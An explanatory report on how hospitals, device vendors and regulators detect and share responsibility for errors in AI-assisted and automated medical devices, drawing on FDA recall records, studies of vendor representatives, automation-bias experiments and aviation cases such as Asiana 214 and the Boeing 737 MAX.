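Surgeons use TruDi, a sinus navigation system, close to the eyes, the brain and major arteries. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions before its manufacturer added AI to the system, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events afterward. Patients are suing over injuries, but the company denies that the system caused them.

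The increase is large enough to justify an investigation, but the counts cannot establish that AI caused it. The reports are unverified, and the two totals may cover periods of different lengths. They also don't count quite the same thing, since the later total explicitly includes adverse events, which are harms to patients that can happen even when a device works properly.

The most important missing figure is the number of operations, because the same report counts are consistent with no change in the rate or with a large increase. To take invented numbers, if surgeons had used TruDi in 10,000 operations before the change and 150,000 afterwards, both periods would have had about 0.7 reports per 1,000 operations. If they had used it in only 20,000 operations afterwards, the rate would have risen about sevenfold, to five per 1,000.

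A higher rate of incident reports would not be enough to blame the AI. News coverage and lawsuits can prompt people to report incidents they would once have ignored, and several people may report the same one. A loose cable or a badly positioned sensor can also make a navigation system inaccurate. An investigator would need to know whether the AI function was on and whether it contributed to the wrong position.

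The counts could also be too low. A surgeon who trusted a wrong position from the device and caused an injury might blame difficult anatomy and never report the device. If automation bias is as strong in surgery as in the diagnostic experiments, some of the most important failures would be the least likely to appear in the FDA's records.

For now, TruDi is better evidence of how hard these failures are to investigate than of how common they are. The company should know how many systems it has sold and which software they run, while the hospitals have the surgical records, so neither can easily work out the rate of harm without the other.

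### A test that could settle the question

The best evidence would come from operating teams using the actual device in a realistic simulation. Researchers would introduce a mode change in some procedures and a wrong output in others, and leave some without a fault so that the team could not count on one. At quiet moments, the researchers would ask the surgeon which mode the device was in and what it would do next.

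The main measurement would be how often the team corrected the fault in time to prevent harm to the patient. Detection time alone is not enough, because noticing a wrong bone outline after 30 seconds is fine if the surgeon is still reviewing the plan but may be far too late if the robot is cutting. The researchers would also need to count false alarms, because a team that constantly stops the device will catch every fault but may still put the patient at risk.

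Such a test needs a fairly large number of trials. If 20 teams each faced one fault and all caught it, the true rate of missed faults could still be as high as about 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. With 300 trials and no misses, the limit would fall to about 1%. A vendor that demonstrates a device to a few experienced surgeons and reports no problems has therefore shown very little about rare failures.

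The teams should include ordinary users as well as the surgeons who helped to develop the device. The test should also compare ways of working. One group might see the software's plan first, while another marks the bone on the scan before seeing it. If the second group caught many more errors, the hospital could make the surgeon's approval more meaningful by adopting that method.

A simulation cannot show how often faults occur in real operations, so hospitals and vendors would also have to combine their records. They would need the number of procedures and, for each one, the software version, the mode, the device's output, any correction by the team and the patient's outcome. Someone would have to review a random sample of apparently successful cases as well, because people can't report errors they didn't notice.

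## Whether vendor staff can monitor the device and step in

If clinicians miss many of a device's errors, the obvious backup is the vendor's employee, who knows the product well and may see it in use several times a week. But the employee can protect the patient only if they see the fault, recognise it, reach someone who can act, and are free to do what the situation requires.

Much depends on where the employee works.

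| | In the operating room | Connected from a distance | In a monitoring centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | The screens, the surgeon and the patient | Whatever the cameras and shared screens show | The recordings that the software passes on |
| What they know | The device, and often the surgeon's habits | The device, but less about the room | What an abnormal recording looks like, but little about the patient |
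| Whom they can reach | The surgeon, immediately | The team, while the connection works | The clinician who ordered the monitoring, through a notification or report |
| What they may do | Advise, and work the controls on the surgeon's direction | Advise, and sometimes take control when the clinician hands it over | Correct the software's labels and notify the clinician |

The employee in the operating room has the best view and is closest to the surgeon, so stepping in should be easiest there.

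### What representatives contribute in the operating room

Most research on vendor staff who attend procedures is about representatives who support implants such as artificial joints, bone plates and heart devices. Neither of the two studies below describes AI in these products. They show how representatives work with surgeons, but not whether a representative can spot a software error.

Gagliardi, Lehoux and colleagues (2017), in *We can’t get along without each other*, interviewed 22 Canadian physicians who implanted orthopaedic or cardiovascular devices. A few kept vendor representatives at a distance, but most relied on them. One surgeon had a representative present for at least 95% of cases. Another described a 13-tray system for replacing a worn-out artificial knee, with about 300 ways to assemble it. The representative could tell the nurses when they had picked up the wrong size.

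That is a useful safety check, and a nurse who rarely sees the system would struggle to provide it. The physicians also thought that representatives made operations shorter and safer. But these were impressions rather than measurements, from 22 of the 561 physicians the researchers invited.

*Salespeople in the Surgical Suite* (O'Connor, Pollner and Fugh-Berman, 2016) reports similar accounts from 19 people, including 15 surgeons and three current or former representatives. One representative recalled a surgeon who broke part of the patient's thigh bone while fitting an artificial hip. The surgeon had not ordered cables to repair the break and did not know how to use them. The representative had brought some as a precaution, and the surgeon asked him to explain the repair step by step.

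The story is good evidence that a representative can know more about a product than the surgeon. But the surgeon had already noticed the broken bone and asked for help. A specialist who spots a wrong bone outline has a harder job, because the surgeon may think everything is going well.

### Whether a representative will speak up

Representatives told O'Connor and colleagues that they followed the surgeon's lead and mostly stayed quiet until the surgeon asked them something. They could not touch anything, so they used a laser pointer to show the staff which instrument to pick up. One ear, nose and throat surgeon said a representative who behaved differently might have to leave the room and not be invited back.

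A specialist often can't be sure that an apparent error is real, and a false alarm could annoy an important customer, though most surgeons would presumably welcome a warning about a real error. This weakens any plan that relies on the specialist to catch errors.

Pay can also affect whether a representative attends. One former representative, who earned a 12.5% commission on sales, was happy to attend an hour-long case that used about $5,000 of equipment, because he could make close to $600. When a case used cheaper products, he compared the commission with the cost of the journey and sometimes suggested to the surgeon that his presence wasn't needed. The patients who had a representative in the room were therefore not always the ones with the most difficult operations. Stryker may pay its Mako specialists differently, but a hospital that relies on them to catch errors should find out how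 they are paid.

Some representatives get too involved in operations. O'Connor and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of 43 industry representatives, of whom 38 had given a surgical team spoken instructions during an operation. Nine had had physical contact with the team or the patient, although professional rules prohibit representatives from touching patients. Sixteen thought they had been excessively involved in an operation.

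### Programming nerve stimulators

Representatives have a larger role in treatment with some devices that stimulate the brain or nerves. For *How physician relationships with neurotechnology companies impact clinical practice*, Parsons, Mwobobia and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 US physicians who used such devices. One said company representatives did much of the outpatient programming of spinal cord stimulators, implants that send electrical pulses to relieve pain. Another said some physicians chose a company mainly because its representative would talk to patients and do most of the work.

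All 13 physicians reported some benefit from working with companies. One, who implants devices that detect and interrupt seizures, valued company representatives' suggestions on where to cut and how much bone to remove, because the representatives had seen many more cases in other surgeons' operating rooms.

Vendor representatives can know a product well and still give bad clinical advice. Transcranial magnetic stimulation, for example, treats depression with magnetic pulses from a coil held against the head. The machine is loud, so treatment guidelines call for hearing protection. One physician had heard that a vendor's trainers were telling new users that earplugs were optional. This second-hand account is weak evidence about that vendor, but it illustrates a mistake that a new user might not recognise.

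Six of the 13 physicians complained about a lack of transparency. When software behaved strangely, representatives sometimes could not give a clear answer because the company was still collecting data, and a surgeon in the middle of an operation could not wait for one. Six physicians also described problems when company staff left, or when a company closed or stopped supporting a device. One had to keep explaining to new customer service staff how the clinic worked.

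All the physicians had professional relationships with the industry, and 12 did research involving it, so they were not hostile outsiders. But thirteen interviews can't show how common these problems are. Parsons and colleagues also describe no AI in the devices, although some respond automatically to brain signals.

Behm (2026), in *2 orthopedic lawsuits to know*, reports that a woman is suing over alleged improper programming of her Eterna spinal cord stimulator, which Abbott makes. She alleges that it worsened her pain, and that a sales representative had said a permanent implant would work at least as well as her trial one. Behm reports no court finding, does not say who programmed the stimulator and mentions no AI, so the case is little evidence of how well representatives program these devices. If the case goes further, the programming records could show who chose the settings and whether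 a physician checked them.

### Remote support for defibrillator implants

Curcio and colleagues tested whether an engineer needs to be in the room during a defibrillator implant. They rehearsed the remote set-up with 20 patients who already had implants, then in 20 practice procedures on mannequins. In 2022 they randomly assigned 30 patients who were getting a new defibrillator to two groups. The engineer was on site for 20 patients and in a separate control room for the other 10.

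The remote engineer had four movable cameras, a voice link and a view of the programmer, the computer that tests and adjusts the implant. The engineer could not operate the programmer, so someone outside the sterile area did so while the engineer explained what to do. In Heeger and colleagues' ablation study, the remote engineers handled the mapping system's settings themselves. Passing instructions through another person is slower and leaves room for mishearing, but it gives someone in the room a chance to question a strange instruction.

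All 30 procedures succeeded, with no major adverse events and no technical failures in the implants after a year. Remote procedures used the laboratory for an average of 84 minutes, compared with 103 minutes for those with an engineer on site. The shorter time might reflect better support, but the two groups also had different mixes of defibrillators. X-ray time averaged six minutes in the remote group and eight in the on-site group. Chance could easily explain this difference (P = 0.5), although the paper describes it as close to statistical significance.

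These results are encouraging for planned implants, but they are a weak test of whether vendor staff can step in, because no emergencies arose. Curcio and colleagues also excluded patients who depended on a pacemaker, whose procedures are longer and less predictable. None of the ten remote procedures had a serious failure, but with so few procedures the true failure rate could be as high as about 26% (the usual 95% confidence limit). The study describes no AI in the defibrillators.

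### Three ways an alert can stop

Monitoring centres have a different problem, because their technicians can review only the data that reaches them. FDA documents describe three failures at two US services, run by iRhythm and Philips. Both services use algorithms to find abnormal heart rhythms, but the FDA does not blame any of the three failures on an algorithm mislabelling a rhythm or a technician misreading one.

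| Failure | Where the alert stopped | How the clinician could find out |
|---|---|---|
| iRhythm's transmission limit | On the patient's device, before it reached the centre | From the final report, after the monitoring period |
| iRhythm's incomplete registrations | In iRhythm's software, where staff could not read it | After someone completed the registration |
| Philips's disabled analysis step | In Philips's software, after the algorithm but before the technician | From a reprocessed report, if the clinician requested one |

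### iRhythm's Zio AT

Zio AT sends recordings to iRhythm while the patient is still wearing the patch. A wireless unit transmits an event when the software detects an abnormal rhythm or the patient reports a symptom. iRhythm's centre should then notify the physician about any rhythm that meets criteria the physician chose in advance. A final report on the whole recording follows.

The FDA's *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023), a warning letter based on a 2022 inspection, says that iRhythm's device stopped sending data for review after 100 patient-triggered events or 500 software-detected events. iRhythm expected this to happen rarely, but customer complaints showed that it was happening more often.

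The physician's instructions did not mention the limit. A small alert appeared on reports when a device was near or at the limit, but it did not explain what this meant or what to do. Patients received no warning. According to their manual, a working device did not flash or make a noise, so a patient had no reason to worry about one that had silently stopped sending.

FDA inspectors counted 28 complaints since June 2019 about serious episodes that physicians did not learn of during the monitoring period because of the limit. In one case, a physician had asked for immediate notice of dangerous rhythms. The patient died, and the physician learned of the rhythms eight days later. Another customer complained that a patient had been in a dangerous rhythm for 32 minutes and lost consciousness, but the clinic did not receive the report for a week. These were the inspectors' observations, not the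 agency's final findings.

The complaints cited in the warning letter include two deaths, but the letter does not show that prompt notification would have saved either patient. The FDA had cleared the device for patients who did not need real-time monitoring, but iRhythm marketed it as "near real-time monitoring" for high-risk patients. A physician who relied on that description could reasonably have expected a faster warning than the service was cleared to provide.

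The second failure involved patients whose registration was incomplete. Zio AT still collected and sent their data, but nobody could read them. The inspectors reviewed 39 such cases, and in some, iRhythm was holding reports until it received billing or insurance information. iRhythm told the FDA that Medicare's billing rules required the registration details. Even if that was right, a physician waiting for an urgent alert needed to know that nobody was reading the patient's data. iRhythm started a recall in September 2022 to tell doctors this.

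iRhythm argued that the transmission limit was part of the design rather than a defect. It said that it notified clinics as a patient approached the limit and offered a replacement patch. The FDA replied that physicians needed to understand the limit before a patient reached it.

Supporters of making the vendor answer for the device argue that it learns about failures from every customer. iRhythm, for example, had known about the registration problem since at least 2017 and had received complaints about the transmission limit since at least 2019, but it had not started the formal investigation that its own procedures required. It learned of both deaths on 25 October 2021, and the FDA received the reports about 11 and 13 months later instead of within the required 30 days. This supports holding a vendor accountable for acting on what it knows rather than trusting it to do so. The letter describes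 the service as inspectors found it in 2022, and iRhythm may have fixed these problems since.

### Philips's cardiac telemetry service

Philips's monitoring software receives heart recordings from patients at home, and an algorithm checks them for abnormal rhythms. A technician then reviews the recordings and contacts the clinician if necessary. According to the FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, some recordings that arrived between July 2022 and July 2024 never reached a technician, including episodes that the algorithm had identified as dangerous or important enough to report.

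The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) traces the problem to a disabled step called "Secondary Analysis". The recall covers about 130,000 units and 41,282 customers, all served by one copy of the software. A central system lets the vendor correct an error for everyone at once, but it also means that one wrong setting can affect thousands of clinics that cannot see it.

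The FDA lists the cause as "use error", a classification it can still change. Whoever made the error was probably not a clinician, since someone had configured the monitoring software incorrectly. Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts* reports that the correction needed no software update, which is consistent with a wrong setting rather than faulty code.

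The FDA knew of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the problem. As with the TruDi reports, these counts don't establish what caused the harm. The FDA also did not state in its notice how many recordings the technicians should have seen.

According to the recall record, Philips's subsidiary Braemar, which makes the software, wrote to customers on 18 December 2024, although Fierce Biotech dates the first notice to November. The American College of Cardiology's *FDA Update* (2025) dates the FDA's public announcement to 13 January. Clinicians then had to log into a website and choose which patients' recordings Philips should reanalyse. Philips did not contact patients, and it would report any urgent event it found in a summary report rather than through the usual urgent channel.

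When the vendor's service failed, much of the work of finding the affected patients passed to clinicians who had done nothing wrong. Involving them makes sense because a clinician knows whether a patient has already been treated for the missed rhythm. But if a clinic overlooked the letter, its patients might not be informed. It would be better for Philips to reprocess everything automatically and leave clinicians to decide what to do about the results.

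### Whether hospitals could do the monitoring themselves

Japan does not allow employees of device manufacturers to monitor patients on clinicians' behalf. Failures like these may support that rule, but it is difficult to find enough hospital staff to do the monitoring instead. *Utilization and implementation of remote monitoring of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (Sheahen, O'hagan and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 50 clinics in Australia and New Zealand that look after patients with pacemakers and similar implants. On average, the clinics estimated that remote monitoring took up 30.2% of their workload. The study does not describe AI in the implants, though it suggests testing AI to manage the alerts.

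Of the 40 clinics that described how often they checked alerts, 33 did so every weekday and only six did so at weekends as well. At most clinics, an alert on Friday night would probably wait until Monday. That delay may be acceptable for many implants, and Sheahen and colleagues say there is no evidence that immediate review improves outcomes. It would not be acceptable for a patient whose physician had asked for immediate notice of a dangerous rhythm.

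Implanted heart recorders take up especially large amounts of staff time. Sheahen and colleagues cite estimates of 6.7 to 8.4 hours per patient each year, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 hours for implants that deliver treatment. A clinic that added 100 patients with heart recorders would need another 670 to 840 staff hours a year, close to half a full-time job.

Vendors already do a lot of the monitoring, but estimates of how much vary. Only five of 42 clinics said that a vendor's representative reviewed their alerts. Industry sources told the researchers that vendors supported more than 55% of monitoring accounts and more than 40% of patients, and that they monitored alerts all year round. "Support" may include jobs other than reviewing alerts, and few private clinics, where vendors are most involved, answered the survey. Sheahen and colleagues found it unclear how hospitals, cardiologists and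 vendors divided accountability. A patient could easily assume that someone was checking alerts at the weekend when the clinic and the vendor each thought it was the other's job.

A hospital that banned vendor monitoring without hiring more staff might make patients less safe. It could instead use the vendor's technicians on nights and weekends, if the contract specifies who receives their alerts and how quickly that person must respond.

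### Why a second watcher may add little

Another option is to have both groups watch the device. If a surgeon and a vendor's specialist each miss 10% of its faults, and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a fault is 10% of 10%, or 1%.

But people often miss the same faults. A subtle error in a bone outline is hard for anyone to see, and the surgeon may have learned what to look for from the specialist's own company. Correlation measures this overlap. It is 0 if one person's misses are unrelated to the other's, and 1 if they miss exactly the same faults. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both miss a fault is:

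0.10 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.055, or 5.5%

The specialist would now catch 45 of the surgeon's 100 misses, which is still useful but only half as many as the simple calculation gave.

The result could be worse if each person relaxes because the other is watching. If each missed 20% of faults instead of 10%, with the same correlation of 0.5, both would miss 12% of faults, which is worse for the patient than the 10% that one careful watcher would miss.

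The Philips failure is an extreme case of shared misses. The software did not send the recordings to any technician, so twice as many technicians would not have caught any more of them.

### What experiments with crews found

Skitka's research on automation bias tested some of these ideas and distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the automated aid did not alert them to it. In a commission error, they follow the aid's wrong advice even though other information contradicts it.

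*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students who did simplified flying tasks on a computer. Half had an aid that alerted them to events such as a gauge entering its danger zone, but it gave no alert for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid still performed better overall, with about 89 correct responses compared with about 84.

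Students also followed the aid's wrong instructions in 3.92 out of six cases on average, even though the researchers had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the aid failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to miss unreported events, which is a concern when a monitoring report leaves out an abnormal rhythm.

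That experiment used student crews, but the follow-up, *Aircrews and automation bias*, found that the bias also persisted in professional crews. Neither training nor on-screen prompts to verify the automation's information had an effect.

These results are a good reason not to assume that two watchers are twice as safe, but they don't show that a vendor's specialist is useless. The specialist and the surgeon have different training and can look at different things, so they may be less likely to miss the same problems than two students watching the same screen. For example, the specialist could check the system's accuracy readings while the surgeon compares the plan with the scan. If both only look at the finished plan and agree that it seems fine, the second review may add little.

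### The records that vendors could share

Vendors have much of the information needed to judge how useful their staff are. For both in-person and remote support, the most useful record would list the device faults in a known number of procedures, with who noticed each fault first, how long that took, what they said and whether the team acted in time. A vendor that reported only the faults its specialists caught would make the specialists look more effective than they are.

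Hospitals also need a comparison with procedures that had no specialist. A representative told O'Connor and colleagues about a hospital that allowed no representatives in its operating rooms and trained its own staff instead. Comparing its results with another hospital's would help, but the two might treat different patients. A fairer test would randomly assign similar cases to different kinds of support, as Curcio and colleagues did, and would cover enough procedures to include some emergencies.

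A simulation with planted faults could also measure how often the surgeon and the specialist miss the same faults, if each records separately what they notice. With 400 faults and a 10% miss rate for each person, there should be about four faults that both miss if their misses are independent, and about 22 if the correlation is 0.5. Researchers could detect that difference fairly easily.

For a monitoring centre, the vendor could publish how many events its algorithm flagged, how many a technician reviewed, how many met the criteria for notification and how long notifications took to reach the clinician. If the algorithm flagged 10,000 events in a week and technicians reviewed 8,000, someone should ask what happened to the other 2,000. A routine count like this would probably have exposed the Philips failure within days or weeks.

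The same count would miss events that iRhythm's transmission limit kept from reaching the centre. iRhythm would have to compare the complete recording from each patch with the events it received during the monitoring period. It could then report how many serious episodes triggered no notification.

Someone outside the company should check a sample of these records. After the inspection, iRhythm reviewed 999,328 past complaints and sent the FDA 13 reports of possible harm or dangerous malfunctions. The FDA still found two complaints that iRhythm should have reported but hadn't.

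## How aviation divides duties between manufacturer, airline and crew

Aviation regulations assign many of the duties that hospitals and device vendors mostly work out between themselves, such as training users and monitoring equipment. Supporters of a written division of duties cite aviation for this reason, although the arrangement failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### From the design to the flight

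Suppose a manufacturer develops an autopilot function that levels the aircraft off at an altitude the pilot has selected. The manufacturer first has to show a regulator that crews can use the function safely. The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe.

In the US, section 25.1302, eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires the manufacturer to show that trained pilots can safely perform every task the equipment involves. The equipment's behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous" and allow the crew to step in. As far as practicable, the equipment must help pilots manage the mistakes they are likely to make with it. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* contains almost the same requirement, but assumes that the crew acts in good faith.

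For the altitude function, the manufacturer might have to show that pilots notice when the aircraft starts to level off and know what will happen if they select a new altitude at that moment. The FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), which explains how to comply, calls for closer scrutiny of features that are new, complex (such as a knob with several modes) or closely linked to other systems.

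The manufacturer may assume that pilots have trained on the equipment and passed a check. This is reasonable, but it makes the safety of the design depend on work that other people do later. If pilots need an unusual case explained before they can understand the altitude display, every airline's course has to include that explanation.

The manufacturer also makes assumptions about how pilots will respond if the function fails. A failure may only add to the pilots' workload if one of them corrects it within seconds, but the same failure could destroy the aircraft if nobody does. The regulator requires the function to be more reliable when the expected result of a failure is worse, so optimistic assumptions about pilots can lead to a less reliable design.

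In the United States, a Flight Standardization Board of FAA specialists evaluates a new aircraft and publishes the minimum training for it. The board also determines whether pilots need a new type rating, the qualification to fly a particular type of aircraft. In Europe, the manufacturer proposes a minimum syllabus as part of its "operational suitability data", and EASA approves it. The manufacturer influences the minimum in both systems because it supplies much of the information about the aircraft.

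The airline builds its own course on this minimum, then trains its pilots and checks them throughout their careers. The European Union requires 48 hours in a simulator every three years, according to *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes clinicians and Lufthansa flight safety staff.

Even with this training, many pilots have gaps in their understanding of the automation. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain events in which properly working automation had done something unexpected, and could use 178 of the questionnaires. The share of pilots who gave only sound explanations ranged from 83% in the easiest case, where an aircraft flew through the radio beam that should have guided it to the runway, to 21% in the hardest, where an aircraft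 missed the altitude limits on a correctly programmed descent.

Neither flying experience nor the source of a pilot's training predicted who would score well. Some events may not have applied to the aircraft the pilots were flying at the time, which could have lowered the scores. Still, the result fits Sarter and Woods's simulator findings and suggests that a type rating is weak evidence that a pilot understands every mode.

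### The captain's authority and the two pilots' tasks

The pilot in command, normally the captain, is directly responsible for the aircraft in flight and has final authority over its operation. US regulations allow the pilot in command to break flight rules as far as an emergency requires.

The captain keeps this authority when someone else is flying. The "pilot flying" controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The "pilot monitoring" watches the path and the instruments, usually handles the radio, and speaks up if something looks wrong. The first officer often flies while the captain monitors, and they announce any change of control aloud.

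A surgeon who directs a Mako specialist is somewhat like a captain whose first officer is flying. But both pilots are qualified on the aircraft and work for the same airline, and monitoring is a formal part of their job. The specialist works for the vendor and has no authority over the treatment.

*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reprints reports from pilots that show how well this works in practice. On one Boeing 757, the first officer was flying and selected a descent mode that gave no protection against going below the altitude limits on the approach. The captain, who was checking the flight computer, caught the mistake somewhat late. He told the first officer to pull up when the aircraft was at about 9,400 feet, 600 feet below the limit.

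After a 737 met turbulence from another aircraft, it switched out of the mode that was turning it to its assigned heading. Neither pilot noticed until air traffic control intervened, and the aircraft ended up about 70 degrees off course. Rosenkrans also cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30–40% of mode changes on the main display. The figure dates from 2004, and pilots may miss fewer changes on newer displays.

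In a more serious example, the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, approached San Francisco too high on 6 July 2013. According to the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the pilot flying selected a mode that made the aircraft begin to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The automatic throttle then went into a "hold" mode, in which it no longer controlled the aircraft's speed.

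The crew did not realise this. The aircraft slowed to more than 30 knots below its target speed and struck a seawall just before the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died. (Ong and colleagues put the number at four, but the NTSB's count is the official one.)

The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still learning to fly the 777. The pilot monitoring was his instructor and the pilot in command, and a third pilot was watching from a seat behind them. All three could see the airspeed, but none acted on it in time.

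The NTSB found that the crew had mismanaged the descent, unintentionally switched off the automatic speed control, monitored the speed inadequately and abandoned the landing too late. It also found that the automation was complex and that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training described it inadequately. Because each party had its own duties, the investigators could compare what each had done with what it should have done. This comparison would be harder after a robot-assisted operation if nobody had recorded who was supposed to explain the robot's modes to the surgeon.

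### What the 737 MAX crews faced

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines than earlier 737s had. In some conditions, the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how MCAS worked:

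1. MCAS could act only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps fully retracted.
2. It took a reading from one of two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.
3. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the horizontal part of the tail, to push the nose down.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still too high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

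On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. As the aircraft took off from Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake, a warning that the wings may soon lose lift. The captain's speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to push the nose down. The crew brought it back up, but MCAS acted more than 20 times in about the last six minutes of the flight. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died.

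A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down movements, the captain used two cut-out switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. He switched it back on, saw the problem return and disconnected it again. The crew then adjusted the stabilizer by hand until they landed.

The captain told an engineer about the disagreeing readings and a warning light, but the NTSB does not list the repeated nose-down movements among what he reported. A hospital could lose important information in the same way if a surgeon worked around a robot's fault during one operation and told the next team only about the error message.

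After the crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the aircraft's manual with the signs of a false sensor reading and an instruction for pilots to use the cut-out switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 read about 59 degrees higher than the right one. The crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but the nose was still too low and they had to keep pulling on the controls.

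The recorded data suggest that the switches were back on about half a minute before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The manual already described the fault and its remedy, so a written warning was evidently a poor substitute for a safer design. Device vendors often send hospitals similar warnings, and a surgeon who has read one may still have trouble applying it during an operation.

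### The response that Boeing assumed

Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A major failure should be rare and might make the aircraft harder to control or add to the crew's workload.

Boeing based this on the assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and need no exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would follow a memorised procedure if the movement continued. Boeing used these assumptions on all its models, and FAA guidance allowed them.

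The NTSB does not say how many seconds "immediate" meant. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, and that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012.

Boeing had also tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the test was easier than the real failure. Its engineers moved the stabilizer the way MCAS would, without simulating the faulty sensor reading that triggered MCAS. The test pilots therefore didn't have to face a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude readings at the same time. The crews of the accident flights did, and had to work out which problem to deal with first.

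The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would". *Safety board*, by Koenig and Krisher, reports Boeing's position that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a longstanding procedure. The Lion Air crew who landed safely offer some support for this, since they did eventually use the procedure. But they did so only after several MCAS activations, and the other two crews who faced the fault died.

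A vendor could make the same mistake with a surgical robot. It might show that surgeons in a quiet laboratory quickly notice when the arm drifts from the plan. In a real operation, the cause of the drift might also set off two alarms and freeze the screen, so the laboratory result would not reliably predict how fast the surgeon would respond.

### How the division of duties failed

The first failure was that pilots knew too little about MCAS. A panel of regulators found that Boeing had withheld key information about the aircraft from pilots and regulators, according to PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019). Indonesia's final accident report concluded that nobody had told the Lion Air pilots how to respond quickly to the malfunction (Euronews, 2019). The report did not attribute the crash to Boeing alone. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) describes nine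 contributing factors, and Euronews mentions inadequate training and maintenance problems as well as design flaws.

The type-training system should have caught the gap. Pilots who already flew the previous 737 needed only a computer-based course, not a simulator session, to move to the MAX. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about MCAS. That group set the training requirements, and it left MCAS out of its report, so airlines had no reason to include it in their courses.

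The FAA's engineers also had incomplete information. The panel that PBS describes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, included members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. In its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel's chairman describes how Boeing first designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns, then extended it during development to low speeds, where it became much more aggressive. He asks whether poor communication was partly why nobody dealt with the possible consequences.

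The FAA had delegated some of the approval work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. The panel found that these employees faced "undue pressures" and that the FAA was not involved enough to assess the MCAS work properly, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

Boeing also had the MAX approved as a modified 737, so some parts of the design had to meet only the rules from 1967. Boeing applied in June 2012, about ten months before the FAA issued section 25.1302, the modern rule on crew errors, so that rule did not automatically cover the MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the process for modified aircraft, but that the process did not deal adequately with the combined effect of many changes. The FDA clears many medical devices by comparing them with earlier ones, and a long series of small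 changes could escape attention there too.

The case strongly supports making the manufacturer answer for its design, because the pilots had little chance of knowing about a function that Boeing had left out of their training. It also shows that written agreements can fail, since everyone's duties were already in writing but one party held back information that the others needed to do their jobs.

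The panel's chairman also concluded that certification should prioritize removing hazards through design and rely as little as possible on pilots to deal with them. For an AI-assisted device, this would mean asking whether the vendor could prevent an error before asking how the surgeon should catch it.

### What changed after the crashes

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019. It required Boeing to fix faults including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the amount of control it had over the stabilizer (FAA, 2022). The redesigned software compares both sensors and acts only once for each high reading, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training before pilots could fly the aircraft again.

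The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It wanted manufacturers who assume that pilots will respond immediately and correctly to consider all the alerts a failure could set off. It also asked the FAA to develop better methods for testing such assumptions, and to require systems that help pilots see which action to take first.

*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains that Congress had for years encouraged the FAA to delegate approval work to manufacturers' employees. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which tightened the rules on delegation. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's path without a command from the crew. The FAA must also review the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates approval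 of a critical feature.

The FAA has carried out part of this. According to its *Certification Reform Efforts*, the agency delegates less to manufacturers and uses independent boards to look for design features whose failure could be catastrophic. It used one for the Boeing 737 MAX and has another for the 777X.

Work on how pilots respond seems to have been slower. A 2023 government review found that the FAA still lacked quantifiable data on human factors, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. In December 2024 GAMA, an industry association, published a method for predicting crew errors, *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis*. It covers errors by qualified crews on the flight deck, so it wouldn't reveal that a manufacturer had left something out of the crews' training.

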